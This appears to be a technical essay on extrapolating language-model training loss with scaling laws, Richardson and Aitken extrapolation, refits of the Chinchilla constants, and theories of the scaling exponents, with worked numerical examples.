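Least squares with one term is the steadiest of the four and the most biased, and the bias is hard to notice from the fit. The three losses lie within 0.014 nats of the fitted curve, a misfit that could easily be attributed to chance if the noise were near the upper end of the measured range, but the forecast is off by nearly eight times as much.

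Error bars may not reveal the problem either. *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets* (2025) describes a standard way to compute them, which combines the covariance matrix of the fitted constants with the forecast's sensitivity to each constant to get the forecast's variance. This calculation assumes that the formula is correct. With known seed noise of 0.0027 nats, the one-term fit in the table would have a standard error of 0.005 nats, less than a twentieth of its actual error.

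Lourie and colleagues ask which measurements a fitted forecast depends on most. They take the simplest case, a power law without a floor, which is a straight line on logarithmic axes. Let u be the logarithm of scale (compute, for instance), and suppose there is one measured loss at each of K scales. The forecast of the logarithm of the loss at a target u\* is a weighted sum of the measured log-losses, with weights

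h_j = 1/K + (u\* − ū)·(u_j − ū)/S

where ū is the average of the u_j and S is the sum of their squared distances from ū. The weight h_j is the leverage of measurement j. An error of ε in that measurement moves the forecast by h_j·ε.

Their example uses four equally spaced scales and a target one step beyond the largest. The leverages, from smallest to largest scale, are −1/2, 0, 1/2 and 1. An error in the largest run therefore passes into the forecast in full, one in the smallest run passes in at half size with the sign reversed, and one in the second-smallest has no effect. If the target is four steps beyond the largest run, the same formula gives −1.4, −0.3, 0.8 and 1.9. Errors at the ends of the fitted range affect the forecast most, and their effect grows with the distance to the target. Lourie and colleagues therefore recommend using most of the tuning compute on the largest of the small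 scales, with a few compute-intensive runs.

The leverages in this formula grow without limit because the logarithm of compute does. Zhao and Ren make the same point about exponents, noting that a small error in the slope causes a larger prediction error the further one extends the line, and that having to estimate the floor adds to the uncertainty. If the exponent is known, one can extrapolate the loss itself against C^(−α), instead of its logarithm against the logarithm of compute. Infinite compute then lies a finite distance away, at C^(−α) = 0, so the noise factor for one elimination in the example never exceeds 3.8.

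Lourie and colleagues also tested how well small runs determine the floor when the fit must estimate the exponents too. They drew independent samples of 128 runs at each of four model sizes, from 4 million to 34 million parameters, and fitted a scaling law to each sample. The fitted curves agreed closely near the data, but their floors differed widely. Extrapolating over about one order of magnitude had worked well in their other experiments. But much further out, a forecast is mostly an estimate of the floor, and they consider such estimates unreliable until the loss begins to level off.

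The way the loss floor is fitted can change which design looks better. In one comparison of two Transformer versions, the one that normalises the input of each block (pre-norm) scaled better over the sizes trained than the one that normalises the output (post-norm). Post-norm appeared to overtake pre-norm at some larger scale when each version had its own fitted floor, but pre-norm stayed ahead when both had to share one. The predicted ranking at large scale therefore depended on the floor, which the runs barely determined.

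### Richardson's method with error bars

Neither elimination nor an ordinary fit gives a good estimate of the error from terms left out of the formula. *Probabilistic Richardson Extrapolation* (Oates, Karvonen and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over curves. The method, called Gauss–Richardson extrapolation, starts with a distribution over plausible curves, keeps those that pass through the measured points, and looks at how widely they spread at the point being predicted.

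Let f(x) be the output of a computation at resolution x, with f(0) the exact answer. The user supplies a bound b(x) on how fast the error shrinks, such as x for a first-order method or x² for the trapezoidal rule. The distribution then contains only curves that approach their limit at least that fast. A kernel describes how smoothly the normalised error [f(x) − f(0)]/b(x) varies with x. The result is a bell curve for f(0), centred on another weighted sum of the measured values with weights summing to 1. One choice of kernel reproduces Richardson's formula exactly, but the bell curve then has zero width, so Oates and colleagues use other kernels.

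Their main theorem covers the case where the user refines every computation by multiplying all the resolutions by the same h below 1. If b is a polynomial and the normalised error has s degrees of smoothness, the extrapolated value's error is at most a constant times h^s times the original method's error bound, so there is no gain when s = 0. The proof requires at least 2r + 4s computations, where r is the degree of b, while Richardson's formula requires s + 1. For r = s = 1, that is six computations compared with two, though in their tests five were enough even where the theorem required more.

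If b is sharp and the kernel has suitable smoothness, the error bars provably cannot become ever more overconfident as h shrinks, because the actual error stays within some fixed multiple of the stated standard deviation. The theorem does not give a value for that multiple. In one test, with a kernel smoother than the theorem allows, the error settled at about 3 standard deviations.

Oates and colleagues applied the method to a simulated heartbeat, whose accuracy depends on the time step and the mesh spacing. They could not compute the exact answer, so they predicted the result of a finer simulation with half the usual time step. A Gaussian process gives a forecast at any resolution, so a target at finite resolution needs no new formula. With enough compute, the method was more accurate than a single simulation at the usual settings on six of seven quantities, such as the smallest volume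 of each chamber. With little compute it did worse, because it had to estimate the error exponents and the smoothness from a few coarse simulations.

When several settings control the accuracy, the theoretical guarantees require many computations, at least 64 for two settings and about 2 × 10^10 for four. Oates, Howey and Karvonen (2026), in *Sparse Probabilistic Richardson Extrapolation*, reduce this number by assuming more about the error. They write f as a short polynomial in the settings plus a remainder that shrinks faster than the total error, estimate the polynomial's coefficients from the data, and model only the remainder with the Gaussian process. The minimum number of computations is then the number of terms in the polynomial, as in Richardson's own method. They prove that the sparse version converges faster than the original computations, and that it can benefit from extra smoothness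 in the remainder even if the user doesn't know about it.

The user also does not have to know which terms to include, because the method adds terms one order at a time and keeps them only if they improve its predictions of computations left out of the fit.

### Whether training losses qualify

Both versions of the method assume that f is deterministic, so that repeating a computation gives the same number. Training losses violate this assumption, and Oates and colleagues leave random simulators to future work. A forecaster could add a noise term to the Gaussian process, which is routine in statistics and would widen the error bars sensibly, but the theorems on faster convergence do not cover that case.

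With h = 1/C as the resolution, the small exponent is a problem because the error shrinks as h^(1/6), which is not a polynomial. Oates and colleagues suggest replacing such a bound with a larger polynomial, but none exists here. Any polynomial that is zero at h = 0 shrinks at least as fast as h, and h^(1/6) shrinks far more slowly. Using x = C^(−1/6) as the resolution solves this, since the error bound is then x and the running example is a parabola. The substitution requires the exact exponent, and every correction term must be a whole power of x. A correction term in C^(−1/4) would be x^1.5, which the theory does not allow.

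The same substitution works for the Chinchilla law. With x₁ = N^(−α) and x₂ = D^(−β), the law becomes E + A·x₁ + B·x₂, a plane with three unknown constants, E, A and B. According to the sparse theory, three suitably placed noise-free runs would determine them, which is the same number that ordinary elimination requires.

A more serious difficulty is that the theorems describe a limit in which all the runs move towards x = 0, but x falls very slowly as compute grows. Dividing x by 10 takes a million times the compute. In the example, a hundredfold range of compute takes x only from 1 to 0.46, and even the target run, with ten thousand times the compute of the last small run, is at 0.1. In the 2026 paper's simulations of two colliding spheres, none of the extrapolation methods improved on the raw results until Oates and colleagues had scaled the three accuracy settings down to about 10^(−10)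 of their starting values. Before that point, Richardson's method made the results worse. Training loss is much smoother than the resting place of a bouncing ball, so it may well behave better, but the theorems don't provide a way to tell from the small runs alone whether they are close enough to the limit.

For noisy losses, the sparse version also adds less than its theory suggests. With its most cautious kernel, which treats the remainders at different resolutions as unrelated, the forecast formula reduces to an ordinary least-squares fit of the chosen powers. With three runs, it would therefore give the third row of the table above for a single power and the fourth row for two. The sparse version then adds only a procedure for choosing the powers, which needs at least one more run than the fit has terms. The running example with its correction term would need a fourth run.

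## What happens when the exponents are not known

The forecasts in the running example used a known exponent, 1/6. A developer with real training runs has to estimate the exponent from those runs, or take it from a theory or someone else's fit.

### Estimating the exponent from three runs

Take three runs, each with r times the compute of the one before, that end with losses L₁, L₂ and L₃. Under the one-term law, every step divides the reducible loss by r^α, so it also divides the drop from one run to the next by r^α. Therefore

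r^α = (L₁ − L₂)/(L₂ − L₃)

The α that satisfies this equation is the observed exponent. Without its correction term, the running example has drops of 0.3824 and 0.2606 nats. Their ratio is 1.468, which matches the expected value of 10^(1/6).

Richardson's formula for the floor is L₃ − (L₂ − L₃)/(r^α − 1). Replacing r^α with the ratio of the drops gives

E = L₃ − (L₂ − L₃)²/[(L₁ − L₂) − (L₂ − L₃)]

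This is Aitken's delta-squared formula, which needs neither the exponent nor the coefficient. Alexander Aitken introduced it in 1926, though Seki Kōwa (died 1708) had already used an early form of it to compute π.

The same ratio also gives a forecast for 10^25 FLOP, which is four tenfold steps beyond the last run. The drop at each step is 1/1.468, or 0.681, of the previous drop, so the loss should fall by a further 0.2606 × (0.681 + 0.681² + 0.681³ + 0.681⁴) = 0.437 nats, to 1.920, as before.

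That works because the three losses are exact. The denominator in Aitken's formula is a difference between two differences, only 0.122 nats here, so a small error in any loss can change the estimates substantially. Suppose the middle run ends 0.5% too high, at 2.631 nats instead of 2.618. The observed exponent falls from 0.167 to 0.130, the estimated floor from 1.80 to 1.57, and the forecast at 10^25 from 1.92 to 1.81. With the exponent fixed at 1/6, the same error moves the forecast only to 1.90. If the middle run instead ends 0.5% too low, the observed exponent rises to 0.204, the forecast to 2.01, and the estimated floor to 1.94, which is above the loss the target run would reach.

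Larger errors can make the estimated floor implausible or undefined. If the middle loss is 1.6% too high, the estimated floor is zero. If it is 2.3% too high, the two drops are equal, so the observed exponent is zero and the formula divides by zero. Both errors are smaller than the seed differences of up to 3.5% that Choshen and colleagues cite.

For small independent errors, the noise factor of the three-run forecast is 9.9, compared with 3.2 for one elimination with a known exponent. Seed noise of 0.0027 nats gives a standard error of 0.027 nats, and seed noise of 0.016 nats gives about 0.16 nats, more than the target's whole reducible loss.

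Assuming a wrong exponent biases the forecast even when the losses are exact. With 0.15 in place of 1/6, one elimination on the runs at 10^20 and 10^21 FLOP gives a forecast of 1.88 nats, which is 0.036 too low. The third run, at 10^19 FLOP, is only weak evidence of the error, because the two larger runs and an exponent of 0.15 imply a loss of 2.986 there, close to the actual 3.000.

The observed exponent can also differ from the leading one. With the correction term from the previous section included, the three runs give an observed exponent of 0.210, because the correction term steepens the early part of the curve. The resulting forecast of 1.960 is still closer to the true 1.923 than the 1.859 from one elimination with the correct leading exponent, because the higher exponent partly accounts for the correction term. A fourth run at 10^22 would lower the observed exponent to 0.199. This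 drift towards the leading exponent of 1/6 is a sign that a correction term is present, but seed noise of 0.0027 nats gives the second estimate alone an error of about 0.011, which is as large as the drift.

### Why a lower floor goes with a smaller exponent

Assuming a lower floor makes the reducible loss larger in every run. The same drop in nats is then a smaller fraction of the reducible loss, which implies a smaller exponent. Two runs are therefore consistent with any floor below the lower of their losses, with a different exponent for each floor. Only the curvature can distinguish these fits, and measuring it takes a third run.

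Each curve in the table passes exactly through the running example's losses at 10^19 and 10^21.

| Floor (nats) | Exponent | Loss at 10^20 | Loss at 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 0.191 | 2.609 | 1.98 |
| 1.8 (true) | 0.167 | 2.618 | 1.92 |
| 1.7 | 0.148 | 2.624 | 1.87 |
| 1.5 | 0.122 | 2.634 | 1.78 |
| 0 | 0.052 | 2.659 | 1.45 |

Moving the floor from 1.7 to 1.9 changes the middle loss by 0.015 nats and the target's loss by 0.11.

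The power law in the last row has no floor, and its exponent is less than a third of the true one. The same effect appears in real data. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, trained small transformers to predict random walks on graphs and reanalysed published results for language models. They warn that leaving out the floor can easily make exponents look less than half their true size. For six models from Pythia, an openly published suite, leaving it out nearly halved the exponent for model size and increased the fit's mean squared error almost tenfold.

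Adding runs narrows the choice of curves, though perhaps less than hoped. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, looked for all the curves that fit a set of runs about as well as the best one. The usual search from many starting points doesn't show how far its best result is from the true optimum, or which other curves would have fit. Their algorithm divides the space of constants into boxes. After a change of variables, raising any constant can only raise the predicted losses, so the predictions at two opposite corners of a box bound every prediction inside it. The algorithm discards boxes that cannot contain a good fit and keeps splitting the others.

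For a one-variable law, the values of the floor, coefficient and exponent that fit the runs almost equally well form a long, thin, curved region, much like the family in the table. On one synthetic set of runs, two curves had fitting errors within 1% of the minimum, but at 300 times the largest training compute, their estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 74.6. This 1% cutoff is strict, because with normally distributed noise, a conventional 95% interval would admit fits more than 1% worse than the best unless there were nearly 400 runs.

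Mlodozeniec and Frei then fitted the two-variable law in the usual way to four published sets of runs, including those from Chinchilla and Llama 3. Among fits at least as good as the one returned, the predicted compute needed to reach a target loss varied by factors of 14 to 146. Some of that spread comes from poor optimisation, since the returned fits had errors 2% to 180% above the minimum. Certifying the full range of forecasts for five constants would have taken too much computation at such small tolerances, so they searched for the extreme fits locally, and the true ranges are at least as wide as those they found. Their analysis also treats each measured loss as exact and ignores differences between seeds.

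Using runs that all have the same ratio of tokens to parameters can create a second ambiguity. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) shows that when the exponents for model size and data are equal, such runs determine only two of the four constants in the formula that Kaplan and colleagues fitted. The Chinchilla law has the same problem, because its two error terms then shrink at the same rate and the runs determine only their sum. The ambiguity doesn't affect predictions for a target run with the same ratio, but the fit cannot predict the loss at a different ratio.

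### The fitted values

Kaplan and colleagues reported exponents of 0.076 for model size, 0.095 for data and 0.050 for compute, all without a floor. The floorless curve in the table above has an exponent of 0.052, although the law behind it has an exponent of 1/6. The closeness is partly luck, since the example is invented, but it shows that a missing floor can produce an exponent as low as theirs. (The two groups' training recipes and ways of counting parameters differed too.)

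Hoffmann and colleagues included a floor and obtained much larger exponents. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, checked that fit by recovering the data from a published figure. They read each run's size and compute from the position of its dot, and its loss from the dot's colour, with the loss precise to about 0.01 nats. They left out five outliers and fitted the same formula to the remaining 240 runs.

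| Constant | Hoffmann and colleagues, unrounded | Refit, with standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Floor E (nats) | 1.6934 | 1.8172 ± 0.03 |
| Model-size exponent α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 ± 0.02 |
| Data exponent β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 ± 0.02 |
| Compute exponent αβ/(α+β) | 0.155 | 0.178 |

Besiroglu and colleagues trace the discrepancy to the original optimiser, which stopped before it had found the best fit. Rounding the data exponent from 0.2849 to the published 0.28 widened the discrepancy, because it inflates the data term by about 13% at 10^11 tokens.

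The early stopping also explains why the original error bars were so narrow. In the repeated fits used to measure uncertainty, the optimiser had barely moved from its starting point. Hoffmann and colleagues gave an interval only 0.001 wide for the exponent a = β/(α + β), which sets how fast the best model size grows with compute. Besiroglu and colleagues estimate that such precision would take about 600,000 runs, and their own 80% interval is about 0.05 wide. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) recovered the data independently and found an interval 0.045 wide.

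A third fit to the Chinchilla data, from *Neural Scaling Universality* (Liu and Gore, 2026), fixes the compute exponent at 1/6, a value the paper argues for on theoretical grounds, and gives a floor of 1.76 nats. The next table gives the compute-optimal losses calculated from all three fits.

| Fit | Compute exponent | Loss at 10^19 | Loss at 10^21 | Loss at 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.155 | 2.92 | 2.30 | 1.84 |
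| Liu and Gore | 1/6 | 2.93 | 2.30 | 1.88 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.178 | 2.93 | 2.31 | 1.91 |

At 10^19 and 10^21 FLOP, the fits agree to within about 0.01 nats, roughly the precision of the recovered losses. At 10^25 FLOP, they are 0.07 nats apart. If the refit were exactly right, reaching the lowest of the three forecast losses would take several thousand times the target's compute. As in the invented example, the fit with the higher floor has the larger exponent.

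Even fits to a single dataset can give a range of exponents. When Barkeshli and colleagues fitted the Chinchilla runs separately at each model size, most of the data exponents lay between 0.3 and 0.6. When they estimated the loss surface with a small neural network instead of an assumed formula, they got a compute exponent of 0.16.

### Theories that derive exponents from the data

A theory that predicted the exponent would remove the need to estimate it. In one family of theories, the exponent depends on the structure of the training data.

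*A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2020) starts from the idea that a network maps its inputs onto a surface, or manifold, with fairly few dimensions, d. A model with N parameters can divide this manifold into about N regions, each about N^(−1/d) wide. If the model is roughly linear within each region, its prediction error is proportional to the square of the width. The excess loss is proportional to the square of the prediction error, so it shrinks as N^(−4/d), and the model-size exponent is 4/d.

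Sharma and Kaplan ran controlled tests of the prediction by training "student" networks to imitate random "teacher" networks with 2 to 19 input features. They estimated d separately, using the distances between neighbouring activations in the students' last hidden layer, and it closely matched 4/α. Results from small image classifiers trained on the CIFAR10 dataset also fit the prediction.

Language models did not match. Kaplan's exponent of 0.076 implies about 53 dimensions, but the measured value in a GPT-2 model with 117 million parameters was over 90. This does not contradict the theory, which gives 4/d only as a lower bound on the exponent, because data with a simple structure can be easier to learn. The method for measuring d is also unreliable above about 20 dimensions. But Kaplan's exponent came from a fit without a floor, and the refitted Chinchilla exponent of 0.348 implies only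 about 11 dimensions, much further from the measured value. The lower bound calculated from the measured dimension is about an eighth of the Chinchilla exponent, too low to be of much use to a forecaster.

Other theories derive the exponent from the spectrum of features, meaning how quickly their importance declines. Suppose feature number k adds k^(−1−a) to the loss until the model learns it, and a model of size N learns the first N features. The unlearned features then add roughly N^(−a)/a to the loss, which is a power law in N with exponent −a. The quantization model applies similar reasoning to discrete skills. Many linear and kernel models of this kind have exact solutions. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, object that these models have fixed features, while language models learn theirs during training.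 Liu and Gore add that most of the solvable models minimise squared error instead of the loss that language models use.

Cagnetta and colleagues derive a data exponent from two measurable properties of text. The first is how fast the correlation between two tokens weakens with the distance n between them, which they assume follows n^(−b). The second is how fast the uncertainty about the next token falls toward a limit as the context length n grows. They assume the gap to that limit shrinks as n^(−g).

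In a sample of D tokens, random fluctuations hide correlations weaker than about D^(−1/2). The model can therefore use context only up to the distance n at which n^(−b) equals D^(−1/2), or n = D^(1/(2b)). Substituting this distance into n^(−g) gives an excess loss proportional to D^(−g/(2b)). The derivation assumes that the model learns to use context within this distance quickly enough that its remaining errors there are negligible.

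Tests of the formula used GPT-2-style and LLaMA-style transformers trained on TinyStories, a set of simple machine-written stories, and on WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles. The predicted slopes matched the measured ones well, with no constants adjusted to fit the learning curves. But estimating g required training a model on a large sample and recording its loss at each context length, so a developer could not get the exponent from word counts alone. The estimates of g were 0.325 for TinyStories and 0.265 for WikiText.

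According to Liu and Gore, this theory predicts data exponents of 0.14 to 0.19, well below the Chinchilla fits. The two may not be comparable, because Cagnetta and colleagues consider only the case where data, rather than model size or compute, limits the loss. If their exponents applied to compute-optimal training, combining them with a model-size exponent of 0.35 would give a compute exponent of 0.10 to 0.12. One elimination would then give an estimate of 1.75 to 1.82 nats for the running example's target, which is below or barely above the example's true floor.

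*From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) derives neural scaling laws from older regularities in language, such as Zipf's law, which relates a word's frequency to its rank. Its formulas require the data exponent to be smaller than the model-size exponent, but Kaplan and colleagues found the data exponent to be larger. According to the paper, such derivations probably cannot explain the full variety of fitted values, and there is no known theoretical derivation of the law for compute.

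### The case for fixed exponents

Liu and Gore, by contrast, hypothesize that general properties of transformers and of the loss function fix the exponents for model size and data at 1/3 each, and that the details of the data and architecture change only the coefficients. The formula for compute-optimal training then gives an exponent of (1/3 × 1/3)/(1/3 + 1/3) = 1/6 for compute.

The data exponent comes from softmax, the operation that turns a model's scores for all the possible next tokens into probabilities. To give one token nearly all the probability, the model must make its score much higher than the rest. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions*, study how the spread of the scores, s, grows during training. When s is already large but still well below the spread that would match the data, the excess loss is proportional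 to 1/s, and its slope with respect to s is proportional to 1/s². Training increases s at a rate proportional to this slope:

ds/dτ ∝ 1/s²

Here τ is training time, measured as the sum of the learning rate over all steps. Integrating gives s ∝ τ^(1/3), so the excess loss shrinks as τ^(−1/3). The derivation doesn't require a power law in the data. *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (2026) extends the argument to the softmax functions inside attention, each of which can add a term of the same form.

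The model-size exponent combines two effects. A model represents more features than its internal vectors have dimensions, so the features interfere with one another and add an error proportional to 1/m, where m is the number of dimensions (the width). Its ℓ layers do similar work and average out one another's errors, leaving an error proportional to 1/ℓ. The number of parameters N is about 12m²ℓ, so when width and depth grow in proportion, each grows as N^(1/3) and both errors shrink as N^(−1/3).

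The evidence is strongest for the time exponent. Liu and colleagues found it in a one-layer toy model, in variants with extra layers or power-law data, and in a classifier of handwritten digits. They also found it in the published training checkpoints of the Pythia and OLMo language models. When Liu and Gore let the exponent vary for four Pythia models between 70 million and 12 billion parameters, they got values between 0.31 and 0.37.

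Their other fits with free exponents are mostly close to the theory, with some exceptions.

| Data | Quantity | Fitted exponent | Theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | Width | 0.87 ± 0.06 | 1 |
| Chinchilla | Depth | 0.97 ± 0.20 | 1 |
| Chinchilla | Training tokens | 0.34 ± 0.01 | 1/3 |
| Farseer | Parameters | 0.30 ± 0.01 | 1/3 |
| Farseer | Training tokens | 0.349 ± 0.009 | 1/3 |

Farseer, a separate family of models with 404 published losses, has a model-size exponent about three standard errors below 1/3. The free exponents still imply a compute exponent of 0.161, close to 1/6.

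These tests are weaker than they look. Liu and Gore dropped the 10 Chinchilla runs with the least data and the 80 Farseer runs with the highest loss, arguing that the law holds only for well-trained models. They chose how many runs to drop by fixing the exponents at their theoretical values and minimising the uncertainty of the fit. The free-exponent fits used the same selected runs, so they are not fully independent checks. The 1/6 law also fits seven compute-optimal Chinchilla points almost perfectly (R² = 0.9995), but the three Chinchilla fits compared above show that a good fit over this range does little to determine the exponent.

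The range of model sizes is limited too. Liu and Gore acknowledge that Pythia supports the width and depth laws less conclusively than the time law. The Pythia fit estimates three constants from six models, the largest with 12 billion parameters. The Chinchilla models reach only slightly larger sizes.

The softmax derivation also ignores gradient noise and assumes that training only scales up weights that already point in the right direction. In Pythia, the spread of scores stops growing partway through training while the loss continues to fall at the same rate. Liu and colleagues attribute the later fall to weights changing direction, which their derivation does not cover. The result is also in terms of τ, which is proportional to the number of training tokens only if learning rates and batch sizes are comparable across runs.

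Experiments by Barkeshli and colleagues support half of the hypothesis. They trained two-layer transformers on random walks over a graph whose roughly 50,000 connections were placed at random, so that neither the graph nor the walks contained a power law. The loss still followed a power law, but the model-size exponent changed with the data. As the training text became more complex, this exponent fell from 0.98 for text generated by a model of word pairs to 0.55 for the output of a one-layer transformer and 0.50 for that of a two-layer transformer. The data exponent stayed near 0.5 throughout, well above 1/3.

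Some of this may be compatible with fixed exponents. The transformers had a fixed depth of two layers, and if only width grows, an error of 1/m can shrink as N^(−1/2) instead of N^(−1/3). Text generated from word pairs is also far less predictable than real text, so the condition that one token gets most of the probability may fail. Liu and Gore similarly suggest that their work and that of Cagnetta and colleagues could be reconciled if exponents depend on the data early in training, when predictions are still spread over many tokens, and settle at 1/3 later.

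### What a known exponent would be worth

If Liu and Gore are right, they have supplied the exponents that Richardson's method needs. The coefficients would still vary between recipes, but elimination cancels them.

In the running example, fixing the exponent lowers the noise factor from 9.9 to 3.2. Matching that precision with an estimated exponent would take about ten times as many repeats of each run. With the exponent fixed, two sizes of run would be enough for a forecast, and the third could test it or cancel a correction term. But the theory does not give the exponents of the correction terms, so cancelling one would still require guessing its exponent.

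Equal exponents for model size and data would also make the small runs easier to choose. With any fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, both error terms would shrink as C^(−1/6), so the small runs would only have to match the target's token-to-parameter and width-to-depth ratios, and would not have to be compute-optimal.

A fixed exponent can be useful even if it is slightly wrong. In the running example, using 0.15 when the true value is 1/6 causes an error of 0.036 nats. Estimating the exponent from three single runs typically causes a larger error once the seed noise exceeds about 0.004 nats.

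The same noise makes it hard for a developer to check the theory on a new training recipe. With seed noise of 0.0027 nats, the observed exponent from three runs has a standard error of 0.009, so 1/6 and 0.15 are less than two standard errors apart. With noise of 0.016 nats, the standard error is 0.055, and a developer could not reliably distinguish 1/6 from 0.10 with three runs.

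## Whether the loss follows a power-law expansion at all

A known exponent helps only if the reducible loss is a power of compute, or a sum of powers. The trapezoidal rule's error has this form by the Euler–Maclaurin formula, but no comparable theorem covers the loss of a trained transformer. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats the scaling law as "a local empirical model" because the slope can differ between experimental regimes.

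A power law fits the loss well. Barkeshli and colleagues compared power laws with exponentials, giving both a constant floor. The power laws' squared errors were 50 to 100 times smaller for loss against data and, with one exception, 5 to 100 times smaller for loss against model size. But an exponential is a weak alternative. The test shows that the loss flattens slowly, as a power law does, but it doesn't distinguish a single power from a sum of two powers or from a power multiplied by a logarithm.

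### Candidates for the next term

A forecaster has to know a correction term's form to cancel it, and that form differs among the few settings where researchers can derive it.

The simplest is text in which each token depends only on the token before it. A program can learn such text by counting how often each pair of tokens occurs. Barkeshli and colleagues show that its expected loss after D tokens is

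L = E + B/D + O(1/D²)

Here the exponents are whole numbers, as in numerical analysis. They also report that Kaplan's group designed its 2020 formula for model size and data to expand in whole powers of 1/D when data are plentiful. But the whole-number exponents found for counting do not carry over to networks. When Barkeshli and colleagues trained transformers on random walks over a graph, which have the same one-token memory, the data exponent averaged about 0.75.

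*Renormalization group for deep neural networks* (Peraza Coppola, Helias and Ringel, 2025) derives correction terms for networks that learn from data with a power-law structure. It starts from infinitely wide networks, whose outputs follow a Gaussian distribution, and treats effects such as finite width as a small disturbance. The exponents then depend on the data. For the values simulated in the paper, the formulas contain the powers 1/6, 1/5, 1/4, 3/10, 1/3, 5/12, 1/2 and 1 of the number of training examples. The leading exponent, 1/6, happens to match the running example's, but the next, 1/5, is so close that ten times more data shrinks the second term by only 7% relative to the first. Eliminating such terms one at a time would be hopeless with noisy losses. The theory uses squared error and does not describe language models, so it shows how closely spaced the exponents in an expansion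 can be but does not predict their values for language models.

Others leave the second exponent free. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) fits the loss with a floor and two powers of compute, using a separate pair of exponents for each optimiser. It justifies the second power partly with a simplified model from *4+3 Phases of Compute-Optimal Neural Scaling Laws* (2024), where the loss also requires a second power. In that model, stochastic gradient descent is applied to random features of data whose inputs and labels follow power laws.

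This choice affects the forecast. The next table shows fits to the running example's three small runs, whose losses with the correction term included are 3.300, 2.757 and 2.422 nats. Each row's fit has a floor, a term in C^(−1/6) and one correction term, and matches all three losses exactly.

| Correction term | Fitted floor (nats) | Forecast at 10^25 FLOP (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| C^(−1/4) | 1.85 | 1.945 |
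| C^(−1/3) (true) | 1.80 | 1.923 |
| C^(−1/2) | 1.76 | 1.896 |
| C^(−1) | 1.72 | 1.869 |

The forecasts span 0.076 nats, more than half of the target's reducible loss. A fourth run at 10^22 FLOP would be of limited help, because the predictions in the first and third rows differ by only 0.009 nats at that scale, and seed noise of 0.0027 nats in each of the four runs would give the comparison a standard error of about 0.008.

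### Skills learned in order of frequency

A different account explains why the loss should follow a power law. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) suppose that predicting text relies on many separate skills, which they call quanta, such as recalling a fact or carrying out an algorithm. A network either has a skill or lacks it, and it learns the most frequently used skills first.

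Suppose that a share p_k of all tokens relies on skill k, with p_k proportional to k^(−(1+α)), and that each token relies on only one skill. Learning a skill lowers the loss on its tokens from b to a. A network that has learned the first n skills then has a loss of

L_n = a + (b − a)·(p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + …) ≈ a + constant × n^(−α)

The loss falls in tiny steps. Learning skill n removes about α/n of the reducible loss. With α = 0.35, the thousandth skill removes 0.035%, far too little to see on a plot.

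Michaud and colleagues assume that every skill takes up the same number of parameters, so n is proportional to N and the model-size exponent is α. They also assume that a network needs some minimum number of examples to learn a skill. The rarest skill it can learn from D tokens is the one for which D·p_n equals that minimum, so n grows as D^(1/(1+α)) and the data exponent is α/(1+α).

In this simple version the expansion is a theorem again, because the Euler–Maclaurin formula also applies to the sum over unlearned skills:

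1/(n+1)^(1+α) + 1/(n+2)^(1+α) + … = n^(−α)/α − n^(−α−1)/2 + …

The second term is smaller than the first by a factor of 2n/α, which is several thousand after a thousand skills. If language models worked exactly like this, one Richardson elimination would be enough.

The evidence is mixed. Michaud and colleagues trained small networks on an artificial task made of 500 subtasks, whose frequencies followed a power law. Each subtask was to determine whether three particular bits in a 100-bit string had an even or odd sum. The networks learned each subtask rather suddenly, at its own scale, while the average loss fell smoothly as a power law. The researchers' theory predicted the exponents less accurately. For training steps, it predicted 0.29 but the measured value was 0.45, because the networks learned rare subtasks faster than the theory assumes.

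"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" examined seven Pythia language models and found some tokens whose loss dropped sharply at one model size. On most tokens, the loss improved at several sizes, so those tokens would have to rely on several skills at once. The average loss followed a power law with exponent 0.083 for the first six models, but the largest model didn't fit the trend and was left out of the fit. The paper's predicted link between the model-size and data exponents also doesn't match the Chinchilla data as refitted by Besiroglu and colleagues. Their model-size exponent of 0.348 implies a data exponent of 0.26, but they found 0.366.

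### A logarithm in the leading term

The pure power also depends on a detail of the derivation. So far, learning a skill lowers the loss on its tokens by the same amount whichever skill it is. Michaud and colleagues consider a network that falls back on a token's overall frequency when it lacks the right skill. The loss on tokens that rely on skill k is then −ln p_k before learning, which is larger for rarer skills, and zero afterwards. Summing over the unlearned skills gives

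L_n ≈ A·n^(−α) + B·n^(−α)·ln n

If learning instead multiplies the probability of the right token by a fixed factor, the loss falls by the same amount for every skill and the logarithm disappears. The data would be equally hard in both cases, so a power law in the frequency of skills does not by itself determine the form of the loss.

The curve still approaches a power law as n becomes very large, as Michaud and colleagues note, but it does so slowly. With α = 0.35 and their formulas for A and B, the local exponent is about 0.26 after a thousand skills and 0.29 after a million.

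Richardson's method can remove a logarithmic term, but the second elimination must use the same exponent as the first. Suppose each run has r times the compute of the one before, and write R = r^α. The logarithm of compute rises by a fixed amount at every step, so the loss of run s is

L_s = E + (a + b·s)·R^(−s)

One elimination gives

M_s = (R·L_(s+1) − L_s)/(R − 1) = E + b·R^(−s)/(R − 1)

The term with a is gone, and the logarithmic term is now an ordinary power with its original exponent. Applying the same formula to M_s and M_(s+1) gives exactly E.

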